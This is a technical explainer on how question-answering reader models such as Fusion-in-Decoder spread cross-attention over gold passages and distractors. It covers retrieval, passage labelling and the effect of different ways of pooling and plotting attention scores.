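# Testing whether a question-answering model attends to the answer-bearing document among distractors

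## Reader models, answer-bearing passages and distractors

Open-domain question answering means answering factual questions from a large collection of text without being told which text holds the answer. Most systems use one model, the retriever, to select passages from the collection and another, the reader, to answer the question using those passages. Retrievers make mistakes, so engineers usually give the reader ten, twenty or even a hundred passages, hoping that at least one supports the answer. Passages that don't support it are called distractors.

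A correct answer does not prove that the reader relied on the right passage. A reader asked where Ada Lovelace was born may take "London" from a passage that gives her birthplace, copy it from a passage about her death, or produce it from what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge). To distinguish these cases, researchers inspect the reader's attention weights, numbers that set how much each piece of the input contributes at each step of the computation. The weights form an attention map, with the words of the answer on one axis and the words of the passages on the other. If most of the weight falls on the passage that supports the answer, this suggests that the reader has identified the right document. That inference depends on the right passage being labelled correctly, and it is stronger when the other passages are hard to distinguish from it.

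### How a retriever chooses passages

In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) split the December 2018 English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each and compared two ways of finding the few relevant to a question. Many later studies copy this set-up.

The older way is BM25, a formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. A rare shared word counts for more than a common one: "Lovelace" narrows the search a great deal, "born" hardly at all. Repeating a word helps less and less, and a long text earns less for each match, because a long text will contain many words by chance. In symbols, the score is a sum over the question's words $t$:

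$$\text{score} = \sum_t \ln\frac{N - n_t + 0.5}{n_t + 0.5}\cdot\frac{f_t}{f_t + k_1\,(1 - b + b\,L/\bar{L})}$$

Here $N$ is the number of passages in the collection, $n_t$ the number that contain the word, $f_t$ the number of times it occurs in this passage, $L$ the passage's length and $\bar{L}$ the average length. Engineers choose the constants $k_1$ and $b$. In a collection of 21 million passages, a word that occurs in 21,000 of them has a weight of about 6.9, and a word that occurs in 2.1 million has a weight of about 2.2. Karpukhin and colleagues set $k_1$ to 0.9, so in a passage of average length a single occurrence contributes 53% of the word's weight, and ten occurrences contribute 92%. The length discount has little effect in their collection, where nearly all passages are equally long, but it matters far more for whole articles.

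BM25 matches words without regard to meaning, so it can miss a passage that answers a question in different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which a passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron" would answer. Their own retriever, DPR, can match "bad guy" with "villain" because it uses two neural networks to turn the question and the passage into lists of 768 numbers, then ranks passages by how well the lists agree. They tested both methods on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries whose answers annotators had marked in Wikipedia. DPR placed a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 78.4% of the questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. So even with DPR, a reader given 20 passages had none containing the answer for about a fifth of the questions.

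### Attention as a weighted average

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and revises it layer by layer. Attention lets one token's vector take in information from other tokens. The model computes a score for each of the other tokens, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and averages the tokens' vectors using those weights. The conversion, called softmax, raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

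Many of the readers in this literature have two halves. An encoder turns the input into one vector per input token, and a decoder writes the answer one token at a time. Inside each half, tokens attend to one another, which is self-attention. Cross-attention links the halves: at each step the decoder takes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, write the operation in terms of queries, keys and values. If $H$ stands for the decoder's current vectors and $X$ for the encoder's output, then

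$$Q = W_Q H,\qquad K = W_K X,\qquad V = W_V X$$

$$s_{ij} = Q_i \cdot K_j,\qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},\qquad O_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij} V_j$$

The matrices $W$ hold numbers that the model learned in training. The query $Q_i$ belongs to position $i$ of the answer, and the key $K_j$ and value $V_j$ belong to token $j$ of the input. A query and a key that point in similar directions have a high score $s_{ij}$. Softmax turns the scores into the attention weights $a_{ij}$, and these fix the proportions in which the values enter the output $O_i$. (Many descriptions of attention also divide each score by the square root of the key's length, to keep scores from growing with the size of the vectors. The version above omits this.)

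An attention map displays the weights $a_{ij}$. For each answer token, these weights sum to one over all the tokens of all the passages, so one passage can gain weight only if the rest of the input loses it. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute attention in parallel, and each head has its own matrices and produces its own map. T5-base, a small encoder-decoder model that many of these studies use, has 12 decoder layers with 12 heads each, so each answer token has 144 sets of cross-attention weights.

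### Fusion-in-Decoder

Most studies of cross-attention over passages use Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) as the reader, which Izacard and Grave (2020) built on T5 in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*. FiD takes a question and up to 100 retrieved passages. For each passage, it joins the question, the title of the Wikipedia article and the passage's text into one string, with a short marker before each part, and truncates the string to 250 tokens. The encoder processes each string separately, so tokens from different passages don't attend to each other. FiD then concatenates the encoder's outputs into $X$, which has one row per token, up to 25,000 rows in all. The decoder cross-attends to all of $X$ as it writes the answer. FiD is named for this step because it is the only one that combines information from different passages.

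Encoding the passages separately takes much less computation, because self-attention compares every token with every other token in the same input. For 100 strings of 250 tokens, each head in each layer makes 6.25 million comparisons if the strings are encoded separately and 625 million if they are encoded as a single text. With separate encoding, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of passages rather than to its square.

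Izacard and Grave evaluated their reader by exact match (EM), the percentage of answers identical to an accepted answer after lowercasing both and removing articles, punctuation and extra spaces. On Natural Questions, a FiD reader with 770 million parameters and BM25 retrieval scored 44.1, while a T5 model with 11 billion parameters and no passages scored 36.6. The passages help, but a 2020 model could already answer more than a third of the questions from parametric knowledge. For those questions, a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used any passage.

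FiD's answer does not depend on the order of the passages, which makes it convenient for experiments. The encoder processes each passage's string separately and counts positions from the start of that string, so swapping two passages leaves their vectors unchanged and only moves blocks of rows within $X$. In the first cross-attention step, the query is also unchanged, so every key has the same score as before. The softmax denominator and the sum that gives $O_i$ add the same terms in a different order, so the output is identical. The next layer therefore starts from identical input, and the argument repeats up to the choice of the answer token. This requires that the cross-attention scores contain no term for position, which is true in T5. Oh and Thorne (2023) made the same derivation in *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering* and confirmed it by shuffling the passages at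 random. Decoder-only models, which include most chatbots, read all the passages as one numbered sequence, so the order can change their answer.

The result applies to the order of the passages, not to which passages are included. Adding a passage doesn't change how the others are encoded, but it adds terms to the denominator of every softmax. If the added passage's keys match the query well, it takes attention weight away from the passage that supports the answer.

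### Gold passages and two kinds of distractor

A gold passage is one labelled as supporting the correct answer. The source of the label varies by dataset. For Natural Questions, Karpukhin and colleagues searched their own collection for the passage that matched the text the annotators had marked, and discarded the question if they found no match. TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, had no usable annotations, so for each question they took the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer, and discarded the question if none of the top 100 did. Each procedure removed about a quarter of the training questions.

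Karpukhin and colleagues also defined the kinds of negative passage that later experiments reuse. A random distractor is a passage drawn at random from the collection. For the question about Ada Lovelace's birthplace, it might describe a Norwegian football club. A BM25 distractor is a passage that BM25 ranks near the top for the question and that shares most of the question's words but does not contain the answer. It might cover Lovelace's childhood illnesses and her tutors without naming a place. They also used a third kind, the gold passages of other questions, which read like evidence but concern something else.

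Oh and Thorne measured how much the choice matters. They gave a FiD-large reader trained on Natural Questions 2,539 questions from that dataset, first with only the gold passage and then with one to four distractors added. They counted how often an answer that was right with the gold passage alone changed when distractors were added.

| Distractors added to the gold passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
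| Random | 0.75% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| BM25 | 8.3% | 12.5% | 14.8% | 15.9% |

A single BM25 distractor changed about four times as many answers as four random ones did. The gold passage was always present and FiD's output doesn't depend on passage order, so neither a missing answer nor an unlucky position can explain the difference. Random distractors are therefore an easy test for attention maps. A reader model can distinguish a football club from a mathematician by topic alone, so a map that shows more attention on the gold passage than on four random passages may reflect only the difference in topic.

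Distractors did not always hurt. Oh and Thorne also counted a question as solved if the reader answered it correctly at any context size tried so far, and this count rose above the score with the gold passage alone. A running count can never fall, so its steady rise means little, but any rise shows that the reader correctly answered some questions with distractors present that it had missed with only the gold passage.

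FiD-large is small by present standards, so its percentages are mainly of historical interest. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on three commercial models, though the strongest models of late 2026 are not among them. The benchmark has 270 questions about 85 long PDF documents. Each model received the source document alone or with two or four others of 10 to 40 pages each. The team found topical distractors by searching for documents on the source's subject, and removed those that revealed the answer. They used the topical distractors of other questions as random distractors, so that both kinds came from the same pool. Another language model judged the answers. The table gives the percentage correct.

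| Model | Source alone | + 2 random | + 2 topical | + 4 random | + 4 topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Topical documents lower gpt-5-mini's score more than random ones do, by eight questions out of 270 with two distractors and eleven with four. The difference is statistically significant when the two sizes are pooled (p = 0.016). Gemini-3.5-flash's score barely changes with either kind, and with four documents it is slightly higher among topical ones. Grok-4.3 scores significantly below its source-only score only with four topical documents. Each figure comes from a single run. The topical sets are somewhat longer than the random ones (a median of 278,000 characters against 251,000 with two distractors), so length may account for part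 of the difference between them.

These numbers are not directly comparable with those for FiD. Oh and Thorne counted changes among answers that had been right, whereas Luo and colleagues report overall accuracy, in which newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. The inputs also differ, since one study used whole reports and the other used 100-word passages. The effect, where there is one, goes in the same direction as for FiD, but it is small, and for one of the three models it is close to zero.

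The kind of distractor seems to matter more in longer contexts. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tests Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on Natural Questions, replacing easy distractors with hard ones while keeping the total context length fixed. In a 4,000-token context, raising the share of hard distractors from 0% to 80% lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0%. At 128,000 tokens, the same change lowered it from 87.0% to 62.5%, and more than half of that loss had already occurred when hard distractors made up a tenth of the passages.

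Passages that assert a wrong answer are an even harder test than BM25 distractors, which lack the right answer but may not offer a wrong one. In the experiments in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a language model judged the relevance of documents before answering. The model easily separated the evidence from passages that belonged to other questions, but less easily from generated passages that asserted a plausible false answer.

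### Where the gold label fails

All these comparisons rely on gold passages supporting the answer and distractors not supporting it. Few datasets come with a human judgment for every passage, so researchers often count a passage as supporting the answer if it contains the answer string. Izacard and Grave, in their paper on distillation, give the counterexample "Ada Lovelace died in 1852 in London". This sentence contains the right answer to the question of where she was born, since she was also born in London, but it gives no information about her birth. The string rule would still label it gold, and a reader that attends to it would be wrongly credited with finding evidence.

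Short and common answers make false matches more likely. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2023), in *RFiD*, label passages by the string rule and point out that an answer such as "2" appears in passages unrelated to the question. The rule also misses passages that write the answer differently. If the reference answer is "Lionel Andrés Messi", a supporting passage that calls him "Lionel Messi" or leaves out the accent is labelled a distractor, and attention to it counts as a mistake.

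When a human annotator labels one particular passage as the source of the answer, this avoids the London problem but can leave other supporting passages unmarked. Lovelace's birthplace may appear in her own article, her father's, and a list of notable Londoners, but the annotator marked only one of these. Karpukhin and colleagues treat every unmarked passage as irrelevant by default. Their check for the answer string keeps most unmarked supporting passages out of the BM25 distractors, but it would miss one that gives her birthplace as Piccadilly Terrace without naming the city. A random draw from 21 million passages will almost never pick a second supporting passage, whereas BM25 searches for the passages most likely to be one. In a comparison of the two methods, these errors therefore occur mostly among the BM25 distractors and make them look more harmful than they are.

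The string rule also fails on questions that take two steps, but for a different reason. To answer "In which city was Ada Lovelace's father born?", a reader without the relevant parametric knowledge needs one passage that identifies her father as Lord Byron and another that gives Byron's birthplace as London. If the first passage, called a bridge passage, doesn't contain the word "London", the string rule labels it irrelevant. BM25 may well rank it high because it shares "Ada Lovelace" and "father" with the question, and it then enters the experiment as a BM25 distractor. When a reader correctly uses the bridge passage, the attention map would show it attending to a distractor.

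Oh and Thorne give some indication of how common problems with the answer labels are. In a separate experiment, they gave FiD the retriever's passages one after another and noted each passage that changed a right answer to a wrong one. They then read 100 of these cases. In 51, the new answer was acceptable: it spelled the name differently, it was a second correct answer missing from the dataset (such as another actor who had played the same character), or the correct answer depended on the date. Some of the changes in their distractor experiment are probably of this kind too, though the proportion may not be the same because the 100 cases came from retrieved passages. Some passages were still harmful under more lenient marking. When two language models judged whether answers meant the same, the share of questions FiD got right at some point in the sequence was still about nine percentage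 points higher than the share it got right with all 100 passages.

In *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024) used stricter labels to compare a reader's attention to relevant and irrelevant passages. They defined a passage as relevant if it logically entails an answer to the question. To approximate this, they first applied the string rule and classed every passage without an accepted answer as irrelevant. They then gave each remaining passage, along with the question, to a separate question-answering model. They classed the passage as relevant if the model answered correctly and discarded it otherwise.

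To keep a model from labelling questions it had trained on, they split the training questions into two parts, trained a labelling model on each, and had each model label the other part. They also noticed that the labelling models behaved differently depending on whether their training data included all retrieved passages or only those containing the answer, so they trained both versions and kept a passage as relevant only if it passed with both.

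This procedure handles some of the hard cases. It usually filters out a stray "2", because the model is unlikely to select it as the answer. It also labels a second supporting passage correctly, because it tests every retrieved passage that contains an answer instead of relying on one annotation. Passages with variant spellings and bridge passages are still mislabeled because the first step excludes them. The London sentence is a doubtful case. If the passage mentions only one city, a model asked for a birthplace may well answer "London", and the procedure would then label the passage as evidence. Parametric knowledge could have the same effect, because keeping a question out of the training set does not remove what the model had already learned about Lovelace. Akimoto and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels may limit the accuracy of their analysis and recommend human annotation.

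Stricter labels also change which questions remain. Each question needed at least three relevant passages in Natural Questions, or ten in TriviaQA, along with 64 irrelevant ones. This left 2,589 of the 8,757 development questions in Natural Questions and 1,434 of the 8,837 in TriviaQA, presumably the ones about well-documented facts. The labelling model was also a FiD reader, so the labelling removed passages that support the answer in wording FiD cannot handle. Measurements on these data therefore describe how FiD distributes its attention over evidence that a FiD model could already use.

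## From a per-token attention map to a score for each passage

After labelling the gold passage and the distractors, researchers still have to calculate how much attention each passage received, because the reader only computes attention weights for individual tokens. A FiD reader built on T5-base has 144 cross-attention heads, so with 100 passages of 250 tokens it produces 3.6 million weights for each answer token. Researchers score a passage by combining the weights on its tokens into one number, and reasonable ways of doing so can rank the passages differently.

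### Rows and columns of the map

Each weight has four indices: layer, head, answer token and input token. A heat map has only two axes, so drawing one requires either picking one layer and head or averaging over several. *Attention-guided Generative Models for Extractive Question Answering* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2021) shows an averaged map for a reader model that answers "Stanford University". The map has one row for each token the decoder writes ("Stan", "ford" and "University"), and the attention in these rows falls on "Stanford" and "University" in the passage.

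The rows are easy to mislabel because each one corresponds to a step in which the decoder takes in the previous token and produces the next one. In the forum thread *What the tokens are cross attentions output for?*, a T5 user counted 35 output tokens but only 34 sets of cross-attention weights. The output list began with the start token, which the decoder receives but does not generate, so it has no weights of its own. Anyone who pairs the two lists starting from the first entry will label every row with the token before the right one.

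Even with correct labels, a row may describe the wrong word. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, studied cross-attention in a German-to-English translation model. When the decoder had just taken in "a" and was about to produce "student", the earlier layers attended to "ein" and the later ones to "Schüler". They compared the most-attended German word in each row with human word alignments. In the best layer, the alignment error was 47.7% when they matched each row to the word produced and 29.8% when they matched it to the word taken in. This matters less for scoring passages, since neighbouring words of a short answer usually come from the same passage.

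The columns are hard to interpret for a different reason. By the time the decoder attends to "London", the encoder has mixed information from the rest of the string into that token's vector, so the weight on "London" is not weight on that word alone. Attention rollout is meant to undo this mixing by combining the weights of successive layers and tracing them back to the input. Chefer (2021), in *Generic Attention Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi Modal and Encoder Decoder Transformers*, objects that rollout doesn't distinguish positive from negative contributions. In FiD, however, the encoder mixes tokens only within one passage's string, so a total for the whole passage is safer to interpret than any single cell of the map.

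### Sum, mean and uniform share

Suppose a reader receives three passages, and the weights for one answer token, averaged over layers and heads, are distributed as follows.

| Passage | Tokens | Attention share | Mean per token | Uniform share | Attention share ÷ uniform share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 50 | 0.30 | 0.0060 | 0.167 | 1.8 |
| Distractor A | 200 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
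| Distractor B | 50 | 0.20 | 0.0040 | 0.167 | 1.2 |

A passage's attention share is the sum of the weights on its tokens. Distractor A has the largest share, with half of all the attention, but it also has two thirds of the tokens. If the reader gave every token the same weight, A would get 0.667, which is its uniform share. A gets less than that, while the gold passage gets nearly twice its uniform share. The mean weight per token gives the same ranking as the ratio in the last column, because the ratio is the mean multiplied by the total number of tokens (0.006 × 300 = 1.8). The ratio also has a natural reference point, because a value above 1 means the reader gives the passage more attention than its length explains.

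Some researchers instead define the uniform share by passage, so each of the three would get one third. The ratios then become 0.9, 1.5 and 0.6, and A again has the highest. Readers therefore need to know which definition a paper uses to interpret a figure "relative to uniform".

Both the sum and the mean are valid. The sum gives the proportion of the weighted average that comes from a passage, which is half for A. The mean is better for judging whether the reader has singled out the gold passage, but it dilutes attention concentrated in one part of a long passage. If A were the gold document and the reader put all 0.50 on one ten-token sentence in it, A's mean would still be 0.0025. The two measures nearly agree for 100-word Wikipedia passages because their lengths are so similar, but the choice between them can determine the result for whole reports or web pages of uneven length.

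A passage's score also depends on which tokens are counted as part of it, because FiD encodes each passage together with the question and the article's title. Facebook's released FiD code averages over all of these tokens and leaves out only the padding added to short strings. Xu and colleagues also include the question in their sums. Suppose ten of the gold passage's 50 tokens are the question and hold 0.10 of the attention. The passage's own text then has only 0.20, or 0.005 per token.

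Another option is to count each passage's high-attention tokens instead of adding up attention weights. Berchansky, Izsak and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Retrieval-augmented Reader Models via Token Elimination*, took the tokens with the most attention, for instance the top 10% of the input, and counted how many came from each passage. They gave a FiD reader 100 passages, including the gold one. In the second decoder layer, the gold passage supplied more of the top 10% than any other passage on all three datasets. At 30%, it lost that lead on two datasets, and at 50% it no longer stood out on any.

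Part of this decline is arithmetic, as the three-passage example shows. If attention is spread evenly within each passage, the top 10% consists of 30 tokens, all from the gold passage. The top 30% consists of the gold passage's 50 tokens and 40 from B, so the gold proportion falls to 56%. The top 50% contains 50 tokens from each passage, so the gold proportion is a third. The proportion falls even though the weights stay the same, because the gold passage has no more tokens to add. This effect alone can't make the gold passage rank below other passages of the same length. That requires some of its tokens to rank below theirs, and Berchansky and colleagues conclude that a looser cut-off lets in noise.

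### Answer tokens, layers and heads

The shares in the example are averages over heads, and an average can hide large differences. The same figures would result from these three heads:

| Head | Gold | Distractor A | Distractor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Head 1 attends almost entirely to the gold passage, but the mean over heads does not show this. Taking the maximum over heads would reveal it and rank the gold passage first. With 144 heads, however, some head is likely to favour almost any passage, so the maximum can also give distractors high scores. Taking the mean or maximum over layers has the same problems.

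Published studies compute this score in quite different ways. Xu and colleagues use only the last decoder layer, average its heads, and take the attention at two steps, when the decoder writes the first token of the answer and when it writes the last. They multiply a passage's attention share at the first step by its share at the last, so a passage needs attention at both to score well. If the shares in the example were the same at both steps, the scores would be 0.09 for gold, 0.25 for A and 0.04 for B. The passages rank in the same order as they do with the sum, but A's score is 2.8 times gold's instead of 1.7 times.

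Using this score on Natural Questions, Xu and colleagues ranked a passage containing the answer first for 62.7% of the questions, compared with 50.4% for a retriever trained by Izacard and Grave. The comparison provides little evidence about the formula, because Xu and colleagues had also trained their reader to attend to the answer string and then counted any passage containing that string as relevant.

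Xu and colleagues' results without this extra training are a reason for caution about relying on the last layer. When they extracted answers by taking the most-attended positions in that layer, a base-sized reader scored 41.6 EM on Natural Questions and a large one scored 35.2, although the large reader's written answers were better (52.6 against 48.0). They suggest that a deeper model depends less on the alignment between last-layer attention and the answer's position when it writes an answer.

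Berchansky and colleagues average only over heads, keeping layers and answer tokens separate. Their readers wrote answers of up to 300 tokens, and in most layers the gold passage's share of the top 10% peaked around the twentieth token. Two-word answers end well before that point, so the best token position for measuring long answers may not work for short ones. In preliminary tests, averaging over all layers up to the one they were examining made no difference to how well they could discard unneeded tokens.

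### Izacard and Grave's passage score

The best-known score comes from Izacard and Grave, who wanted to train a retriever without labelled passages and used the reader's attention as a substitute for labels. They take the scores before the softmax, at the step where the decoder writes the first answer token, and average them over the passage's tokens, all layers and all heads. For a passage $p$ with $n_p$ tokens, in a reader with $K$ decoder layers of $M$ heads each,

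$$G_p = \frac{1}{K\,M\,n_p}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{M}\sum_{j\in p} s^{(k,h)}_{1j}$$

Here $s^{(k,h)}_{1j}$ is the score between the query at the first step and the key of input token $j$, in layer $k$ and head $h$. At that step the decoder has received only the start token, so its query in the first layer is the same for every question. Any differences between passages in that layer must come from the keys, which already contain information about the question from the encoder. In later layers the query also contains information from all the passages, so a passage's score depends on which others are present.

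In most software, the weights are easier to get than the scores. In a tutorial for Captum, a library for interpreting neural networks, a question-answering model returns its post-softmax weights for all 12 layers and 12 heads. To get the scores, Facebook's code replaces the model's cross-attention function with one that stores them before applying the softmax.

The difference matters more than it may seem to. Within one head, the softmax gives

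$$\ln a_{ij} = s_{ij} - \ln\sum_m e^{s_{im}}$$

and the last term is the same for every input token. Averaging the scores is therefore equivalent, for ranking passages, to averaging the logarithms of the weights. In other words, $G_p$ ranks passages by the geometric mean of their weights, and very small weights pull a geometric mean down sharply. If the gold passage's 0.30 is spread evenly over its 50 tokens, its geometric mean is 0.006, the same as its ordinary mean. Now suppose that five tokens hold 0.055 each and the other 45 divide the remaining 0.025. The attention share is unchanged, but the geometric mean drops to 0.0009. If A and B are still evenly spread, at 0.0025 and 0.004, the gold passage falls from first place to last. A reader that fixed on one decisive phrase would thus score poorly on $G_p$, even if the phrase was the right one.

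Izacard and Grave tested the score by using it to select passages. Their reader scored 48.2 EM with 100 passages from DPR and 42.9 with only DPR's top ten. With the ten passages with the highest attention scores, it reached 46.8, recovering about three quarters of the loss. They don't name the dataset for this test, but 48.2 is also the EM they report for the same size of FiD on Natural Questions.

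This result is good evidence that the score finds passages the reader can use, but weaker evidence that it finds the gold passage. Nine of the ten selected passages could be distractors, and EM doesn't measure whether the gold passage ranked first or tenth. DPR was also an easy baseline to beat, because it encodes the question and the passage separately, whereas the reader had already processed the question together with each of the 100 passages before the selection began.

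To compare ways of pooling the scores, Izacard and Grave trained a separate retriever to reproduce the ranking from each one. They trained for one round on Natural Questions, starting from BM25 passages. They then measured how often the retriever's top 20 passages included one with the answer string, and how well a reader model answered questions using the retrieved passages.

| Change to the score | Answer in top 20 (%) | EM |
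|---|---|---|
| None (mean over tokens, layers and heads; first answer token) | 76.4 | 46.8 |
| Maximum over the passage's tokens | 72.5 | 46.0 |
| Mean over all answer tokens | 75.3 | 45.8 |
| Last six layers only | 75.7 | 46.4 |
| Maximum over layers | 75.5 | 46.5 |
| Maximum over heads | 76.1 | 46.8 |

All six retrievers did much better than BM25, which had the answer in its top 20 for 59.3% of the questions and gave an EM of 41.2. The six differ by at most one point of EM, and Izacard and Grave do not report the variation between repeated runs. Taking the maximum over a passage's tokens caused the clearest loss. This suggests that many tokens in a useful passage get higher scores in FiD, which would also explain why a geometric mean works as well as it does.

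Despite these results, the choice of pooling may still matter when someone examines a single map. A retriever learns from tens of thousands of questions, so a score that is wrong about some of them can still train it well. The six versions compared also leave out the two choices that changed the order in the three-passage example, which were adding up the tokens instead of averaging them and using the weights after the softmax.

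### Multiplying by the length of the value vector

In *Atlas*, a system that trains a FiD reader and its retriever together, the team changed the score. Because attention outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, a token contributes $a_{ij}V_j$ and not just its weight. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, therefore measure a token's relevance by the length of this vector,

$$a_{ij}\,\lVert V_j\rVert$$

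where $\lVert V_j\rVert$, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V_j$. As before, they average over heads, layers and tokens. They describe the results as slightly stronger than with the original score. The new score uses weights from after the softmax, however, so it differs from the old one in two respects, and the improvement can't be credited to the norm alone.

In the three-passage example, B's entire 0.20 might fall on the start token of its string, with a value vector a tenth as long as the others. If the others have length 1, multiplying by the norm reduces B's contribution from 0.20 to 0.02. The contributions then add up to 0.82, and dividing each by that total gives the corrected shares.

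| Passage | Attention share | Weight × norm | Corrected share | Corrected share ÷ uniform share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 2.2 |
| Distractor A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Distractor B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.15 |

B drops from above its uniform share to far below it, and from second to third in the mean per token. The other two passages gain a little, although they haven't changed. A still has the largest total because the correction doesn't adjust for its length.

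A token can attract attention and contribute almost nothing because its key and its value come from different matrices. Its key may match nearly every query while its value is close to zero. This can be useful to the model. The weights of a head must add up to one even when the input holds nothing that the head needs, and a token with a short value vector gives the surplus somewhere to go. Researchers call a token that draws attention whatever its content an attention sink, and current chat models have them too. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of language models that refine a whole text in several rounds, sets out why the effect is so small. A sum of vectors can't be longer than the sum of their lengths, so before the final matrix $W_O$ the output of a head obeys

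$$\Big\lVert \sum_j a_{ij}V_j \Big\rVert \le \sum_j a_{ij}\,\lVert V_j\rVert$$

If 90% of the attention weight is on tokens whose value vectors have length 0.1 and the rest is on tokens whose value vectors have length 1, the output has length at most 0.19. The layer adds this output to the vector it already had, so that vector hardly changes.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured this in BERT, an encoder that predicts missing words. Using 992 pieces of Wikipedia text, they compared each token's weight with the length of its value vector after multiplication by $W_O$. The separator tokens that BERT puts between paragraphs received large weights but contributed little. The more weight a separator had, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). The relation was weaker for commas and full stops (−0.25) and almost absent for ordinary words (−0.06).

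So the correction should matter most where special tokens or punctuation absorb a lot of attention. It will often change little for ordinary words, because vector lengths in a typical head varied by only about 22% around their average across all tokens. But Kobayashi and colleagues found that common words have shorter vectors than rare ones, which would lower the score of a passage full of "the" and "of". These BERT results may not carry over to a FiD reader, but the correction also helped with cross-attention in their translation model. It lowered the best layer's alignment error from 29.8% to 25.0% when they matched each attention row to the word the decoder took in, and from 47.7% to 41.4% when they matched it to the word the decoder produced.

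The length of a contribution doesn't determine its effect. The Atlas score leaves out $W_O$, which can shrink a long value vector or stretch a short one. Contributions can also cancel. If one head adds a vector for a token and another head adds its exact opposite, their lengths sum to twice the length of one vector, but their combined contribution is zero. Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this by adding up a token's vectors from all heads before they measure the length. Contributions from different tokens can cancel too, and neither score accounts for that. The inequality above therefore shows only that the output must be short if all the heavily weighted vectors are short. It doesn't guarantee a long output when the vectors are long.

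### Colour scales and normalised rows

A heat map involves a few more choices, which captions rarely mention. In the version of the example where B's start token has a weight of 0.20, suppose the rest of the attention is spread evenly within the other two passages. Each gold token then has a weight of 0.006 and each token of A has 0.0025. If the colours run evenly from white at zero to black at the highest weight, the gold tokens are 3% of the way to black and A's tokens a little over 1%. Both look white, so the reader appears to attend only to B.

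If the scale ends at 0.01 instead, with everything above that black, the gold tokens are 60% of the way to black and A's are 25%. This makes the preference for the gold passage obvious, but the start token looks less than twice as dark as a gold token, although its weight is 33 times as large. A logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 1 keeps all three visible, with the start token at 83%, the gold tokens at 44% and A's at 35%. However, the gold tokens then look only slightly darker than A's, although their weights are 2.4 times as large. All of these maps are accurate, but they would leave different impressions on someone who didn't read the scale.

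Normalising the rows can mislead in a similar way. Some software divides each row by its largest weight, so that every answer token has at least one cell in full colour. A row with one strong peak still shows that peak correctly, but a row with exactly equal weights appears in full colour from end to end. The viewer can no longer tell which answer tokens had concentrated attention and which had attention spread thinly over the whole input.

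People who draw attention maps also often remove special tokens and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. Without the start token, the gold passage's share becomes 0.375 and A's becomes 0.625. This is reasonable if the start token contributes almost nothing, and here the results are close to the corrected shares of 0.37 and 0.61. But rescaling can inflate trivial differences. If a head puts 0.95 of its attention on the start token, rescaling multiplies every other weight by 20, and a head that had almost no effect may appear to weight one passage much more than the others.

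Finally, a passage's width on the map affects how much attention it appears to get. With one column per token, A is four times as wide as the gold passage, so its paler cells can still look like more attention in total, and in this example they are. Some maps instead use one cell per passage, which must show either the sum or the mean. In this example, the darkest cell is A's with the sum and the gold passage's with the mean.

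## What the maps show in encoder-decoder readers

Several groups, mostly in 2023, measured how attention in FiD readers is divided between supporting passages and distractors. They agree that supporting passages get more attention than an even split would give them, though often less than half of the total, but they disagree about which decoder layers show this preference most clearly. The models they tested are small and old by current standards, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. A 2026 system called INTRA applies the same idea to a newer model, using the decoder's attention to search a whole collection.

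### The gold passage among a hundred

Berchansky and colleagues wanted to discard the input tokens that get the least attention so that readers that write long answers would run faster. This is only safe if the tokens with the most attention come from useful passages, so they checked that first. They took 1,000 questions from ELI5, a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and gave a FiD-based reader 100 passages for each question, including the gold one. The distractors were hard because BM25 picked 250 candidates from Wikipedia, and a second model reranked them and kept the best 100.

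Berchansky and colleagues measured what fraction of the most-attended 10% of tokens came from the gold passage, across decoder layers and over the course of the answer. The fraction was highest in layers 2 and 3 of the 12 decoder layers, and in most layers it peaked near the answer's twentieth token and then declined. FiD-large showed similar patterns.

This fraction has a narrow range. If all 100 passages are equally long, the gold passage has 1% of the tokens, so choosing tokens at random would give a fraction of 1%. The maximum is 10%, reached when every gold token is in the top 10%. At least 90% of the selected tokens therefore come from other passages, however well the reader identifies the right one.

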